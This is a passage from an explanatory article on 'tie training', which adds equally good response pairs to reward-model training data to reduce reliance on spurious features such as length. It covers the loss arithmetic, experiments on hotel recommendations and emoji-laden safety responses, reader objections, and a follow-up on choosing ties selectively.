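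Suppose two responses are equally good, but the model scores the longer one higher by 1. If the random label favours the longer response, the loss is 0.31, and if it favours the shorter one, the loss is 1.31. The average is 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both responses equally. Training therefore pushes the difference in scores towards zero, which can only happen through changes to the weights on spurious features, because the responses don't differ in quality.

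If ties make up 30% of the data in the earlier example, with an average squared difference in length of 1, the same equation gives a weight of 0.05 on length, down from 0.11, and 0.16 on quality, up from 0.11. Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce the spurious weights in general, measured by their effect on the scores, if an additional stability condition holds. Training only on ties would remove the spurious weights completely, but it wouldn't teach the model to prefer better responses.

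In the neural-network test, accuracy rose from 25% to about 70% when a quarter of the data were ties. Moya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby didn't affect quality but were almost perfectly correlated with it in training. The table shows accuracy when that correlation continued, disappeared or reversed.

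| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ties with small spurious differences added | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Ties with large spurious differences added | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so extra examples can't explain the gap between 77% and 87%. It is less clear how many ties the model needed. The forum post gives their share as 30%, but the paper reports α = 0.3 and defines α as the share of ordinary pairs.

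### Objections to tie training

One reader of the forum post objected that adding data in which the correlation is weaker "seems somewhat like cheating". The reply was that ties are an especially easy way to change the data, because their random labels break the correlation automatically. The researcher doesn't have to know which spurious features the model uses, as long as the responses in some of her ties differ in those features. She could instead train on pairs in which the better response is also the shorter one. This approach reduces the weight on length faster, but it only works for features she can name, and too many such pairs could teach the model to penalize length.

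A harder problem is deciding which responses are equally good. Another reader imagined a careful judge and a hasty one who are fooled by many of the same things. If the careful judge decides which responses tie, those responses are equal only in how good they look after careful study. The reply was that this limit is real, and that tie training can reduce dependence on what fools only the hasty judge but can't correct the careful judge's mistakes.

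Ties can also increase a model's dependence on spurious features. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) calculate how adding a single tie changes this dependence in a linear model. A tie reduces the combined effect of all the features in which its responses differ, which can lower one spurious weight while raising another. Their formula correctly predicted the direction of the change for 99.8% of the ties they tested.

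A simpler rule for choosing ties does not require knowing the spurious features. The researcher trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then chooses the ties that the model scores most unequally. With 500 ties in a new version of the hotel task, accuracy when the correlation reversed was 92.1% with this rule and 74.6% with ties chosen at random. In a second task, where the model had to prefer safe responses regardless of how many emojis they contained, the corresponding accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%.

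This rule also makes mistakes in the pool of ties more harmful. If two responses labeled as a tie actually differ in quality, a good model should score them differently, so the rule may select that pair and train the model to ignore the difference. The experiments largely avoided this problem because the researchers built the ties themselves, by replacing irrelevant hotel details or removing emojis. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from natural preference data.
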